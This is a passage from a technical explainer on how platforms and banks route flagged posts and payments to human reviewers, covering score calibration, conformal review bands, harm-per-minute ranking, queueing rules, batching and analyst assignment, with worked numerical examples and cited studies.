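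The usual way to correct miscalibrated scores is to fit a curve from the model's scores to the observed frequencies in a sample of cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The sample has to include posts that the software decided alone. If it contains only reviewed posts, the curve is a guess for scores outside the range sent to reviewers.

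Calibration can also get worse when the content changes. When Kivlichan and colleagues moved their standard model from Wikipedia to the news sites, its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.78, and its uncertainty estimates became worse at identifying its errors. Its accuracy still rose from 92% to 96% because toxic comments were rarer on the news sites, where a model that labeled every comment harmless would have scored 97.5%. A platform that tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the model was improving. Focal loss, a training method meant to help with rare violations, improved the ranking of comments but made the uncertainty estimates less useful.

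If the scores are wrong but still in the right order, a bank can flag a fixed share of payments, starting with the highest scores, instead of using a probability threshold. Zeimarani and colleagues compared the two rules in their simulator of Brazil's instant payments. With a good model and half the usual number of analysts, the share of losses was 0.399 under the fixed-share rule and 0.314 under the probability threshold. A fixed share flags too many payments in quiet hours and too few during an attack. But when the model's scores became so extreme that they bunched together, the probability threshold failed and the fixed-share rule kept working. A bank that doubts its calibration may reasonably accept somewhat higher losses to protect against that failure.

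It isn't enough for each model to rank posts correctly when a platform compares scores from several models. If its Portuguese model gives 0.70 to posts that are violations half the time and its Polish model gives 0.50 to equally risky posts, a shared threshold between those scores will treat the two groups differently.

### Setting the review band by an error rate

Conformal abstention sets the review band from a chosen error rate instead of from costs, and it doesn't need calibrated scores. Suppose a bank is willing to let its software release at most 10% of frauds. It takes past frauds that it didn't use to train the model and finds the score that at least 90% of them reached, say 0.15. It then does the same for honest payments and finds that 90% of them scored 0.40 or less. The software releases payments that score below 0.15, because "honest" is the only plausible label, and blocks those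 above 0.40, because "fraud" is the only plausible label. Payments between the two scores go to an analyst because both labels are plausible. With a very accurate model, the thresholds can cross and leave a range in which neither label is plausible, and those payments also go to an analyst.

The guarantee holds on average as long as new payments resemble past ones, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to make theirs different. It also has to hold separately for fraudulent and legitimate payments. If the bank pools all its past payments to set one threshold, it can reach 90% overall while getting nearly every fraud wrong, because frauds are rare. Singh and colleagues tested both approaches on 15 data sets. With pooling, the set of plausible labels included the right one for 30.5% of the rare cases on average, and for under 1% in the worst example. With separate thresholds, the average was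 92.2%.

The method can require far more reviews than a company can handle. With separate thresholds it sent 38.3% of cases to people on average, and a version meant to control costs sent 71.9%. The invented platform can review only 0.36% of its posts. A company can shrink the review band by accepting a higher error rate, but this weakens the guarantee. The 10% allowance is also far too high for honest payments, because the bank could block 100,000 out of a million a day. An allowance of 0.1% would limit this to at most about 1,000 but widen the review band.

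The preprint's figures on band size need checking because they conflict. In the text, isotonic regression reduced the share of cases sent to people by 6.8 percentage points for random forests, a common type of model, but in the accompanying table the share rose from 26.2% to 41.3%. The finding that pooled thresholds fail is better supported, since it follows from the arithmetic of rare classes.

### Equal averages with unequal spread

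Many platforms estimate a post's average harm and compare that estimate with two thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that two kinds of post can have the same average harm but very different needs for review. If harm is positive for harmful posts and negative for benign ones, every post in a familiar spam campaign might have a harm of +1. Posts containing a word that is a slur in some communities and a friendly greeting in others would also average +1 if half had a harm of +10 and half had −8.

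Two thresholds treat the spam and the posts with the ambiguous word identically. But reviewing the spam achieves nothing, because removing all of it causes no loss. Removing all the posts with the ambiguous word loses an average of 4 points per post, because half of them were worth 8 points to their authors and readers. Leaving them all up would lose an average of 5. A reviewer who can tell these posts apart therefore saves an average of 4 points per post compared with removing them all.

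The remedy is to estimate the loss from keeping a post and the loss from removing it separately, then take the smaller, as the expected-loss rule does. Lykouris and Weng also multiply the result by how long people will keep viewing the post, and send the post to a reviewer if the total exceeds the loss from adding to the queue. Under this rule, a post far from the borderline can deserve review more than one right on it.

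The estimates can also be uncertain. An average from 4,000 reviewed posts is much more reliable than an average from four. Lykouris and Weng therefore send some posts to people mainly to get labels that improve the model, but they allow only one such post in the queue at a time so that this doesn't use up the reviewers' hours.

### Confident errors

None of these corrections helps much if the model is wrong about a case and gives no sign of doubt. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens when language models answer questions about company accounts. Wang used three openly available models with 8 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Each read an extract from a financial filing and calculated a figure, such as a percentage change. A program marked the answer correct if it was within 2% of the right one, allowing for differences in units.

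To measure confidence, Wang had the models answer each question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. On FinQA, a set of about 6,100 usable questions written by financial analysts, 5% to 19% of all answers were confident and wrong, depending on the model.

He then compared ways of choosing which 20% of the answers a person should check. The output-based methods used the probabilities the model gave to its words, or asked the model whether its own answer was true. They caught 7–25% of the confident wrong answers, and for one model, Llama, they did worse than checking answers at random, which would have caught 20%. The output-based methods missed most of the confident mistakes because they selected answers that looked doubtful.

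The other methods used probes, simple classifiers that Wang trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). One probe used activations from before the model began to answer, and the other used activations from the whole answer. They caught 26–40% of the confident wrong answers. For Qwen, the whole-answer probe also caught 45% of all errors, compared with 37–38% for the output-based methods. For Llama, that probe caught no more errors in total than the best output-based method, but more of the errors it caught were confident wrong answers.

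A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a model through another company's interface can't normally use one. It also needs retraining for each task. When Wang trained a probe on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, it usually did worse than the output-based methods. All the answers in Wang's tests were numbers that a program could mark, and all the models were small. Whether probes would work as well for detecting bullying or payment fraud is unknown.

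Even the best probe missed 60% of the confident wrong answers at this budget. A platform that selects decisions for review only by uncertainty should expect to miss most such errors, and it will find the ones it misses only through complaints or random checks of confident decisions.

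## Ranking the cases that wait for review

The invented platform's models flag 20,000 posts a day, and its reviewers have time for 4,200 of them after the mandatory cases. The order of the queue therefore determines which flagged posts a person sees and how soon.

Meta says three factors determine what its reviewers look at first: how likely a post is to lead to harm, online or offline (severity), how quickly people are sharing it (virality), and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* gives posts related to terrorism and suicide as examples of content that could cause harm offline. Meta does not publish the weight it gives each factor.

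### Harm prevented per minute

A platform can combine the three factors by estimating how much harm a minute of review prevents:

harm prevented per minute = p·s·v / t

Here p is the probability that the post breaks the rules, s is its severity (the harm done per view), v is the number of further views it will get if it stays up, and t is the review time in minutes. Only further views count, because a reviewer can't undo the earlier ones, so a post that nobody will view again scores zero even if a million people have already seen it. Makhijani and colleagues describe a similar measure at Facebook called review value, which is the rate of bad experiences prevented relative to the cost and effort of the review.

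Suppose a reviewer has four minutes left in her shift and five posts are waiting.

| Post | Probability | Severity | Further views | Minutes | Expected harm | Harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 500 | 2 | 450 | 225 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 2,000 | 2 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| C | 0.6 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 600 | 300 |
| D | 0.2 | 2 | 10,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| E | 0.4 | 5 | 1,200 | 2 | 2,400 | 1,200 |

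If she takes the most likely violations first, she reviews A and C and prevents 1,050 units of harm on average. If she takes the post with the highest expected harm, she spends all four minutes on D and prevents 4,000. If she ranks by harm per minute, she reviews B and E and prevents 5,400.

Ranking by harm per minute finds fewer violations than ranking by probability, an average of 0.7 compared with 1.5. There is a 42% chance that B and E are both harmless, compared with 4% for A and C. A manager who judged reviewers by the number of violations they found would prefer ranking by probability, even though it prevents the least harm.

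Ranking by harm per minute can fail when cases don't fit the time available. Suppose only D and a one-minute post worth 1,500 units are waiting. The reviewer takes the short post, has three minutes left and can't finish D, so she prevents 1,500 units instead of 4,000. Choosing the cases that prevent the most harm in a fixed time is a knapsack problem. The failure matters little in a queue that runs all day, because the next reviewer can take D.

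The formula also works only if the post stays up while it waits. If the software has already removed a post and its author has appealed, waiting does damage only if the post was harmless. The platform should then replace p with 1 − p, and severity with the value of the post to each person who would have seen it.

For fraud, the equivalent is

money saved per minute = p·r / t

where r is the amount the bank can still recover. Suppose a €6,000 transfer with a fraud score of 0.50 left the bank yesterday, and the bank expects to get back 5% of it, or €300. If the review takes ten minutes, it saves €15 a minute. A €900 transfer with a score of 0.20 is still on hold, so the bank can recover all of it. If that review takes six minutes, it saves €30 a minute and should come first. Once the hold ends and the money leaves, the bank might recover only 9%, the share that Brazil's recovery scheme returned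 in 2025. The same review is then worth €2.70 a minute. Money-laundering alerts often leave nothing to recover, so a bank has to rank them by a severity weight instead.

### Smith's rule and the c-mu rule

Dividing by review time comes from scheduling theory. Smith's rule, from the 1950s, covers one worker with a fixed list of jobs, each of which adds a constant penalty per minute until it is finished. The worker should start with the job that has the highest ratio of penalty per minute to the time the job takes.

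An example with two posts shows why reviewers should rank cases by harm per minute divided by review time. The first post causes 30 units of harm a minute and takes three minutes to review, so its ratio is 10. The second causes 24 units a minute and takes two minutes, so its ratio is 12. If the reviewer starts with the first post, the second causes 72 units of harm during its three-minute wait. If she starts with the second, the first causes 60 units during its two-minute wait. Each post causes the same harm during its own review in either order, so she should start with the second.

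The c-mu rule applies the same idea to a queue in which new cases keep arriving. Here c is the cost of keeping a case waiting for one unit of time, and μ (mu) is the rate at which a reviewer completes such cases, or one divided by the review time. The reviewer always takes the case with the highest c·μ. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is optimal when the cost of each waiting case grows at a constant rate.

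A variant called the c-mu/theta rule covers cases that may leave the queue before anyone reviews them. Theta (θ) is the rate at which they leave. A post counts as leaving when people stop viewing it. If it leaves at a rate of θ per hour, it lasts 1/θ hours on average, so c/θ is the further harm expected from it if no one reviews it.

The two rules can rank cases differently. Suppose two posts are equally likely to be violations, equally severe and equally quick to review. One gets 100 views an hour for another five hours, and the other gets 60 views an hour for another 20. The c-mu rule ranks the first post higher because it is getting more views now. The c-mu/theta rule ranks the second higher because it has 1,200 views to come, compared with 500. If reviewers will soon reach both posts, the c-mu ranking is better, since an hour's delay allows 100 more views of the first post but only 60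 of the second. The c-mu/theta ranking is better if the queue is so overloaded that reviewers will never reach one of them.

Makhijani and colleagues give several reasons why Facebook could not rely on the c-mu rule. The theory behind the rule assumes that cases arrive at a steady rate and that there are enough reviewers to handle them, and neither was true at Facebook. It also assumes that the platform knows from the start how the harm from waiting will grow, and that this harm grows at a constant or increasing rate. But Facebook learned a post's severity only when someone reviewed it, and a post may gain views more slowly over time.

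The theory also treats the cost as a smooth curve with a slope at every moment. But views arrive one at a time, so the platform has to count them over some period, and the theory has no rule for choosing its length. If a post got 12 views in the last five minutes and 30 in the last hour, its current rate is 144 views an hour based on the shorter period and 30 based on the longer one.

Facebook also found it hard to compare rankings by experiment because each reviewer worked on several queues, so changing the order of one queue affected the others. The company instead used its simulator to replay past cases under different rankings.

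### Waiting to see whether a post spreads

Gocmen and colleagues describe three ranking rules that platforms have used or considered. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability of a violation alone. Meta has multiplied that probability by the number of views in the most recent period, which resembles the c-mu rule. Makhijani and colleagues considered multiplying the probability by predicted remaining views, which resembles c-mu/theta. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta combines the outputs of many models to get the probability, merging them into a single ranking score.

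Gocmen and colleagues argue that the rules based on views are flawed because they ignore what the platform will learn by waiting. In their example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can check one post per period. The text post causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods. The video causes 3 units in its first period. After that, half of all videos cause no more harm, and the other half go viral and cause 6 units in each of the next four periods. Nobody can tell which videos will go viral until the first period is over.

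A new video causes more harm than a new text in its first period (3 units against 2) and more in total on average (15 against 10). Both view-based rules therefore send every new video to the reviewer and leave every text unread, which results in an average of 10 units of harm per period. But half of those videos would have stopped causing harm after one period anyway. If the reviewer instead lets each video run for one period and reviews it only if it goes viral, she can check a text in half of all periods. Each video then causes 3 units of harm and half the texts cause 10, so the average falls to 8.

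Waiting limits the cost of an uncertain post, because a reviewer can still step in if the post takes off. Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a practical rule by capping the predicted views:

priority = p × (views in the last period + predicted value of min(γ, remaining views))

The cap, gamma (γ), reflects the value of a review slot. If the cap is zero, the rule uses only recent views, and without a cap it is close to ranking by all predicted views.

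They tested the rule on the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, giving each video a random probability of violating content policy. Simulated reviewers could review between 1% and 20% of the videos. The capped rule reduced views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with the two existing view-based rules. It also needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews than either rule to prevent the same number of these views. At the invented platform, that would free between 460 and 840 of the 4,200 daily reviews.

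The argument for waiting is sound in principle, but the test doesn't establish how much a platform would gain, and the saving in a real queue could be smaller. The simulation used real view counts but assigned violations at random, regardless of how far a video spread. It also left out differences in severity and review time, and the advantage was weaker on simulated advertisements. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, which helped fund the work through an agreement with MIT.

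### How errors spread through the formula

Because the formula multiplies its terms, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If post B in the earlier example gets 400 further views instead of the predicted 2,000, reviewing B and E prevents 3,000 units of harm, and the reviewer would have prevented more by spending her four minutes on D.

Views are usually the least certain term. A probability of 0.3 can be too low by a factor of about three at most, but a post with a forecast of 2,000 views may get 20 or 200,000. In *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues write that views are hard to predict because they depend on the post itself, resharing, how the platform ranks its feed and who is connected to whom. They list early detection of harmful viral posts as one use of such forecasts.

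Ranking makes the errors worse because it moves posts with overestimated views towards the top of the queue. Suppose ten posts will each get 1,000 views, but their forecasts range from 300 to 3,000. The reviewer starts with the post forecast to get 3,000, which is the largest overestimate. Forecasts can therefore be right on average across all posts but too high for those at the top of the queue.

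Capping the forecast limits this effect. In the YouTube test, Gocmen and colleagues set the cap at about 9.9 million views, which only 1% of the training videos exceeded. On new videos, the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was about 416,000 views with the cap and 1.87 million without it. Part of that improvement is automatic, since a cap limits how large an error can be. But failing to distinguish 10 million views from 100 million does little harm to the ranking, because both would put a post near the top. Even with the cap, the rule did much worse than a version given each video's future views.

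Platforms also can't observe how many more views a post would have had if a reviewer hadn't removed it, so a model that forecasts views learns mostly from posts that stayed up. If harmful posts spread faster than harmless ones, the model will tend to underestimate the harmful posts' views.

Calibration matters more in this formula than in a ranking by probability alone. Suppose one post scores 0.90 and has 1,000 views to come, and another scores 0.30 and has 2,500. With equal severity and review time, the first has a priority of 900 and the second 750. If only 70% of posts that score 0.90 are violations, the first post's priority falls to 700 and it should be reviewed after the second, even though it is still more likely to be a violation.

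*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, tested one such correction, temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a single number fitted to past cases. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error for every model tested without changing any verdict. A team that watches only the verdicts would see no benefit, but the scaling could change which posts reviewers see first.

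### Adding deadlines and chosen topics

Some queues have to meet a target for turnaround time as well as put urgent cases first. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a formula for such a queue at Facebook:

priority = p(escalation) + α × commit(t)

The first term is the predicted probability that a case needs escalation. The function commit(t) grows with the time t the case has waited, and the weight α sets how much waiting counts. If α is zero, waiting doesn't affect the ranking, but if it is very large, reviewers take cases almost in order of arrival.

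If commit(t) is the number of hours waited and α is 0.05, a case with an escalation probability of 0.10 reaches a priority of 0.70 after 12 hours, the same as a new case with a probability of 0.70. If α is 0.01, that case takes 60 hours. At the lower α, a platform with a 24-hour target and a steady supply of urgent cases would miss its target for the less urgent case. In Facebook's simulation, raising α reduced the share of cases that missed the target but made escalated cases wait longer.

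A platform could also keep commit(t) near zero until a few hours before the deadline and then raise it steeply, so that cases with plenty of time left don't delay urgent ones. Neither α nor commit(t) adds review capacity, however. At the invented platform, which has 20,000 flagged posts but can review only 4,200, a large α would fill the reviewers' day with old posts that few people are still viewing. The waiting term suits queues in which every case needs an answer, such as complaints and requests with legal deadlines.

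The other formula was for monitoring posts that were spreading widely, with extra attention to civic issues, health and COVID-19:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Each p is the probability that the post is about one of the topics, and each w is the weight of that topic. With a weight of 4, a post that is 50% likely to be about health counts as if it had twice its predicted views. A post that is 20% likely to be about health gets no boost, because 4 × 0.20 is less than 1. The boost starts when the probability exceeds 1/w, so a weight of 20 boosts even a post with a 6% chance of being on the topic. Since the formula uses the maximum rather than the sum, a post about both health and an election gets only the larger boost.

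Makhijani and colleagues gave all three topics the same weight and increased it step by step. As the weight rose, reviewers covered more of the widely viewed posts on those topics and fewer widely viewed posts overall. A weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in topic coverage, with a loss elsewhere that the researchers describe as modest.

The formula was meant to have people look at whatever was spreading. It has no term for the probability of a violation, so reviewers would spend time on popular posts that were obviously harmless. The plots show that improving one measure worsens the other, but the size of both trade-offs is unknown because Facebook used simulated data and obscured the numbers on the vertical axes to protect company information. Another platform can't copy the weight of 4 and expect the same result.

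### Risk and review value

The harm formula assumes that a reviewer who finds a violation can stop the harm. For a post, she usually can, by removing it. For a payment, how much harm she can stop depends on how much money is left to recover, so the fraud formula uses r instead of the full amount. Park and colleagues account for this more generally by including in their ranking how easily a reviewer could correct each error.

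In one test, ranking by risk and ranking by review value found almost the same number of wrong answers, but the second method found more than twice as many that were fixable. The test included matching correct answers for the wrong ones, so a ranking could not succeed just by picking out longer or more assertive answers.

Under both rankings, almost all of the 144 reviews went to wrong answers, so neither could have found many more errors. But ranking by risk found 43 fixable errors, only a little better than the roughly 32 that choosing answers at random would have found.

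A further comparison kept the same risk scores and changed only the ranking formula. Ranking by risk alone selected 84 fixable errors. Multiplying risk by how fixable an error was raised this to 144, so every review led to a correction. Also multiplying by the error's impact reduced the number to 120, because some of the most damaging errors were hard to fix. A single ranking can't maximise both the number of corrections and the attention given to serious errors, so a platform has to decide which it wants more.

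The advantage of ranking by review value depended on the numbers the researchers chose for how fixable each kind of error was. When they raised the inputs to those numbers by 0.2, ranking by review value found only about 40 fixable errors, slightly fewer than ranking by risk. The advantage remained in 84% of trials with random changes of up to 0.3 in either direction. The experiment supports the argument that risk alone is an incomplete guide, but no human reviewers took part, so it doesn't measure how much time a real team would save.

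### Who sets the severity weights

Post C has a severity of 10, and reviewing it prevents 300 units of harm a minute. If the platform raised that severity above 40, C would take one of the two reviews from E, and above 50 it would rank first. So whoever sets the severity for this kind of post decides whether a reviewer ever sees it.

Platforms decide for themselves how to weigh severity against reach. Ofcom tells them in its codes to consider severity but does not specify how many views of a scam are as bad as one view of a violent threat. A company has some good reasons to control the weights and keep them private. It may need to change them within hours during a riot, and publishing them would help spammers design posts that stay low in the queue. But a company may also give extra weight to harms that draw attention from journalists or regulators, and users cannot check whether it does.

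The formula also needs a severity scale on which a 10 means ten times as much harm per view as a 1, and many scales don't meet this requirement. If policy staff have only sorted violations into five levels, they know that level 4 is worse than level 2, but not that it is twice as bad. Multiplying these levels by views produces numbers that look precise but have little meaning. Park and colleagues, who set their own impact weights by hand, acknowledge that their formula can be read as an expected benefit only if the numbers are meaningful in this way.

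Even when a company agrees on the weights, a model has to estimate which weight applies to each post before anyone has read it. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) uses content review as its main example and treats this "badness score" as an estimate that may be wrong, since the actual severity is known only after review. If the model scores a threat as an insult, the threat may stay so low in the queue that no reviewer corrects the error.

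### Harm to one person

Ranking by views works badly when a post harms one person. Suppose someone sends a teenager a message threatening to publish intimate photographs of her. The model gives it a probability of 0.90 and a severity of 10, only the teenager will see it, and a review takes two minutes. The formula scores that review at 4.5 units a minute, compared with 225 for post A, a minor violation with 500 views to come. The message would need a severity above 3,333 to rank above post B.

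The case for ranking by views is that a post seen by 10,000 people usually does harm 10,000 times. Ranking this way also matches how platforms judge their own moderation. Gocmen and colleagues note that Meta, YouTube and Snapchat all measure the share of views that go to violating content. But this measure counts the threat to the teenager as a single view. A platform that ranks posts to improve the measure will leave her waiting, and the delay will hardly affect its published figures.

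Meta separately emphasizes offline harm, which suggests that its ranking doesn't depend on views alone. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a later version of Lykouris and Weng's paper, reports that Meta researchers have used "integrity value", which is severity multiplied by the sum of predicted future views and a constant. With a constant of 1,000, the message to the teenager would count as if it had 1,001 views. Its value would rise to about 4,500 units a minute and Post B's to 2,250, so the message would come first.

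But the constant may not have this effect in practice. According to the same account, the method selects the post whose integrity value is changing fastest. A constant doesn't change as people view a post, so it seems unlikely to affect which post is selected.

A platform can solve the problem more directly by adding a term for harm that doesn't depend on views:

harm prevented per minute = p·(s·v + h) / t

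If h is 4,000 for a credible threat to a named person, the message to the teenager is worth about 1,800 units a minute and goes ahead of B. Moving it ahead helps only if a review can still prevent the harm, for example by alerting the police or closing the blackmailer's account. The platform could also put such cases in a separate queue with reserved reviewers, so that they never wait behind viral posts. Either way, it has to recognise the threat first, and with private messages it may depend on the victim to report it.

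### Comparing a ranking with a simple rule

A complicated ranking can be worse than a very simple one. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested this on security alerts, whose reviewers are short of time, as fraud reviewers are. He combined about 1.59 million alerts from six computer environments into 47,064 groups. Alerts in a group came from the same machine, had the same signature (the pattern that triggered them) and occurred within the same five minutes. Of these groups, 1,621 belonged to labeled events. Analysts could review about a quarter of the groups each hour.

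His small language model, built for security work, placed 6.0% of the labeled groups within that budget. A rule that used only the number of alerts placed 42.4%. Random selection would have placed about 25%, so the model was much worse than chance. Larger models from the same family reached at most 8.1%.

This is weak evidence against using models to rank alerts in general. The models saw only the signature and a rough count, without the surrounding activity that an analyst would check. The data set reduced to 181 distinct descriptions, so misjudging one common type of alert affected thousands of groups. The score also gave credit for each group rather than for each attack. One larger model retained only 7.8% of the labeled groups, but these included 30 of the 48 attack stages. If a single alert is enough to reveal an attack, the model's ranking was more useful than the 7.8% suggests.

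The test is still a good reason to compare any new ranking with a simple one on the same past cases and with the same review time. For the simple ranking, a platform could use views and a bank could use the payment amount. In the five-post example, ranking by views alone selects D and prevents 4,000 units of harm, almost four times as much as ranking by the model's probability.

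## Grouping cases into batches and assigning them to reviewers

A ranking formula scores each case on its own, but reviewers usually work through cases in batches. A batch might contain one hour's alerts, every post in Polish or all the payments from one phone. How a company forms batches affects who reviews a case, what other cases the reviewer sees with it and how many of them the reviewer's decision also settles.

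### Batches by risk, time and skill

Suppose a bank sorts its alerts into three tiers by risk score and gives those above 0.80 to its senior analysts. This saves the senior analysts' time and lets the analysts in each tier follow one routine. But tiers based only on the score don't account for the amount at stake, so a €50 payment scored at 0.85 goes to a senior analyst while a €5,000 payment scored at 0.35 goes to the bottom tier.

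A low tier is also an obvious candidate for automation. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that considers both the range of scores and the evidence for letting software decide cases in that range. The evidence comes from random audits whose outcomes the bank already knows. Until there is enough evidence, analysts still decide the cases, however low the scores.

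A company can also batch by time, for example by reviewing the top 300 alerts from each hour. Each team then has a predictable workload, and the company can compare all the cases in a batch before assigning any. But the fixed number doesn't adjust for differences between hours. If 900 alerts arrive between eight and nine in the evening and 100 between four and five in the morning, analysts review every trivial alert from the quiet hour and skip the 400th most serious from the busy one. Batching also adds a delay. A Brazilian bank that is allowed to hold a daytime transfer for only 30 minutes can't collect alerts for an hour, because transfers from the first half of the hour would settle before anyone assigned them.

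Batching by skill or language sends cases to reviewers who can understand them. According to Makhijani and colleagues, Facebook moves a case to another queue if no available reviewer has the skills for it. Grouping by skill avoids failed reviews and these transfers, but it can hide a second violation. If a post advertises a fake investment and also threatens a named person, a fraud specialist may judge only the advertisement. A separate queue for each language also leaves some queues with very few reviewers.

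### Copies and linked accounts

If users upload 1,000 copies of the same clip, reviewing them separately at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours. A reviewer can judge the clip once and let software apply that decision to the rest. But the same clip can mean different things in different posts. A recruiter may post footage of an attack as propaganda, while a journalist may post it as news. The software can also match posts incorrectly. If 98% of its 1,000 matches are correct, the other 20 posts get a decision that was made about different content.

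Facebook sometimes splits a report about a whole page into separate cases for individual posts. This makes each review shorter but can hide a pattern. If twenty posts mock the same classmate and each goes to a different reviewer, each may look like teasing.

For banks, the most useful batches often come from a shared account, device or fraud ring. One €90 transfer looks ordinary, but fifteen from accounts opened on the same phone look suspicious. Grouping can also greatly reduce the number of items to review. In the security test by Mayoral-Vilches, each group replaced about 34 alerts on average. But a batch can include legitimate activity, since a family may share one tablet for banking, and a hijacked account contains its owner's genuine payments as well as the thief's.

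Suppose a bank has 600 alerts, 15 from each of 40 linked accounts. Reviewing the alerts one at a time, at five minutes each, takes 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. If an analyst reviews each account's alerts together in 20 minutes, the 40 batches take 800 minutes, or just over 13 hours. The bank saves 2,200 minutes, enough to review another 440 single alerts.

A mistake does more harm when one decision covers a whole batch. If a batch contains 15 alerts and each concerns a €400 payment, one wrong decision can release €6,000 to a fraudster instead of €400, or block 15 payments by an honest customer.

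At an error rate of 5%, the bank should expect 30 wrongly decided alerts, either as 30 separate mistakes or as two wrong batches of 15. The separate mistakes do less damage if the analysts judge independently. When they review a fraudster's 15 alerts one by one, at least one of them will almost certainly recognise the fraud and can have the account closed. When a single decision covers all 15 alerts, the bank misses one fraudulent account in 20.

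At €30 an hour, the saved time is worth €1,100 in pay, much less than the €6,000 cost of one extra wrong batch. It is worth more if analysts spend it reviewing other alerts. If each additional five-minute review prevents €20 of fraud, 440 reviews prevent €8,800, so batching saves money overall as long as it causes no more than one extra wrong batch.

The bank can use some of the time it saves to check for wrongly grouped alerts. Checking two random alerts in each batch individually adds 400 minutes, for a total of 1,200. If three of an account's 15 alerts don't belong with the others, the analyst will check at least one of them 37% of the time. Checking four raises that to 64% and the total to 1,600 minutes, still little more than half the time needed to review every alert individually. Deciding about all 40 accounts at once would be even faster, but then a single decision based on a false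 link, such as a shared café Wi-Fi network, could apply to all 600 alerts.

### Dividing reviewers between queues

Once cases are in separate queues, a company has to decide which queue an available reviewer serves. Facebook's software first chose a segment (a group of queues), then a queue within it, and then a case. Makhijani and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the segment and queue.

Under strict ranking, reviewers take every case from the top queue before they move to the next. If 500 cases a day enter the top queue and the reviewers qualified for both queues can handle only 450, nobody opens the lower one. Under a percentage split, reviewers take a set share of their cases from each queue. With a 60:40 split, the same reviewers take about 270 cases a day from the first queue and 180 from the second. A company can fix the percentages, adjust them to daily targets or let software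 change them during the day.

The researchers simulated strict ranking and a weighted split on 51 queues in one market, divided into segments A, B and C. Most of the cases with high review value were in A and C. Under strict ranking, reviewers took cases from A first, then B, then C. Under the split, 60% of draws went to A and C combined, with A before C, and 40% went to B. When reviewers were scarce, strict ranking prevented more harm because reviewers spent nearly all their time on A. As capacity grew, the split prevented more. Turnaround times in A fell with added capacity under both methods, but much more under strict ranking.

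An example with invented numbers shows why the result reverses. Suppose segments A, B and C have 300 cases each, and a case is worth 10 points in A, 2 in B and 8 in C.

| Reviews available | Strict ranking: A, B, C | 60:40 split | Strict ranking: A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3,000 | 2,040 | 3,000 |
| 500 | 3,400 | 3,400 | 4,600 |
| 600 | 3,600 | 3,960 | 5,400 |
| 900 | 5,600* | 6,000 | 6,000 |

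The starred figure is based on the assumption that 50 cases in C reach their deadlines and expire while reviewers are still working through B. If no cases expired, all three methods would score 6,000, because reviewers would have enough time for every case.

With 600 reviews, the first method clears A and then uses its remaining 300 on B, the least valuable segment. The split reaches 60 cases in C. Ranking C ahead of B beats both methods, so the split may have won partly because the strict ranking put a low-value segment second. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that splits are generally better than strict ranking. A company may have a good reason to put B second, such as a legal deadline, but it should then judge B by whether reviews meet that deadline rather than by harm prevented. As with Facebook's other simulations, the published charts don't show the size of the trade-off.

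### Choosing a reviewer for each case

Some reviewers are better than others at particular cases. Leitão and colleagues argue that a company should choose reviewers for a whole set of cases at once, because the best reviewer for one case may be needed more on another.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one more alert. Ana would be right about the first alert 95% of the time and Ben 90%. On the second, Ana would be right 90% of the time and Ben 60%. If software assigns the alerts in order, Ana gets the first and Ben the second, and they make an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Giving Ben the first and Ana the second raises the average to 1.80.

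Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Feedzai, turn this idea into a four-step method called DeCCaF in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*.

1. Train a model on past alerts to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent.
2. Train a second model to estimate how likely each analyst is to decide a given alert correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision per past alert, along with the true outcome. A single model covers the whole team, so it can use patterns common to all the analysts when one of them has decided few cases.
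3. Weight the training examples by the cost of getting them wrong. If a missed fraud costs as much as 17.5 false alarms, each fraudulent example gets 17.5 times the weight of an honest one.
4. Collect a batch of alerts, enter how many each analyst can take, and search for the best overall assignment.

The last step chooses the assignments xᵢⱼ to

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

Here qᵢⱼ is the cost-weighted estimate that decision-maker j will be right about alert i, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if j gets the alert and 0 otherwise. Each alert must go to exactly one decision-maker, which can be an analyst or the software. Each analyst j must receive exactly Hⱼ alerts, the number set for that batch, though a company can treat Hⱼ as a maximum instead. If an analyst is ill, the company can set her Hⱼ to zero without retraining anything. The researchers used a general-purpose solver and found no significant improvement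 from running it for more than 60 seconds.

The second step is the hardest to carry out with real data. Leitão and colleagues point out that a company can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through. If an analyst wrongly declines an honest purchase, the company may never find out about the mistake and can't use it to train the model.

DeCCaF also leaves out the cost of waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models cases waiting in a queue for experts and includes both that cost and the cost of each review.

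### Tests with simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications to open a bank account. The data set contains a million artificial applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. One model raised the alerts, and nine simulated analysts and a second model each decided about a tenth of them. The researchers varied how many alerts the first model raised and how costly a missed fraud was, and ran each of the six combinations 25 times with different training histories and workloads.

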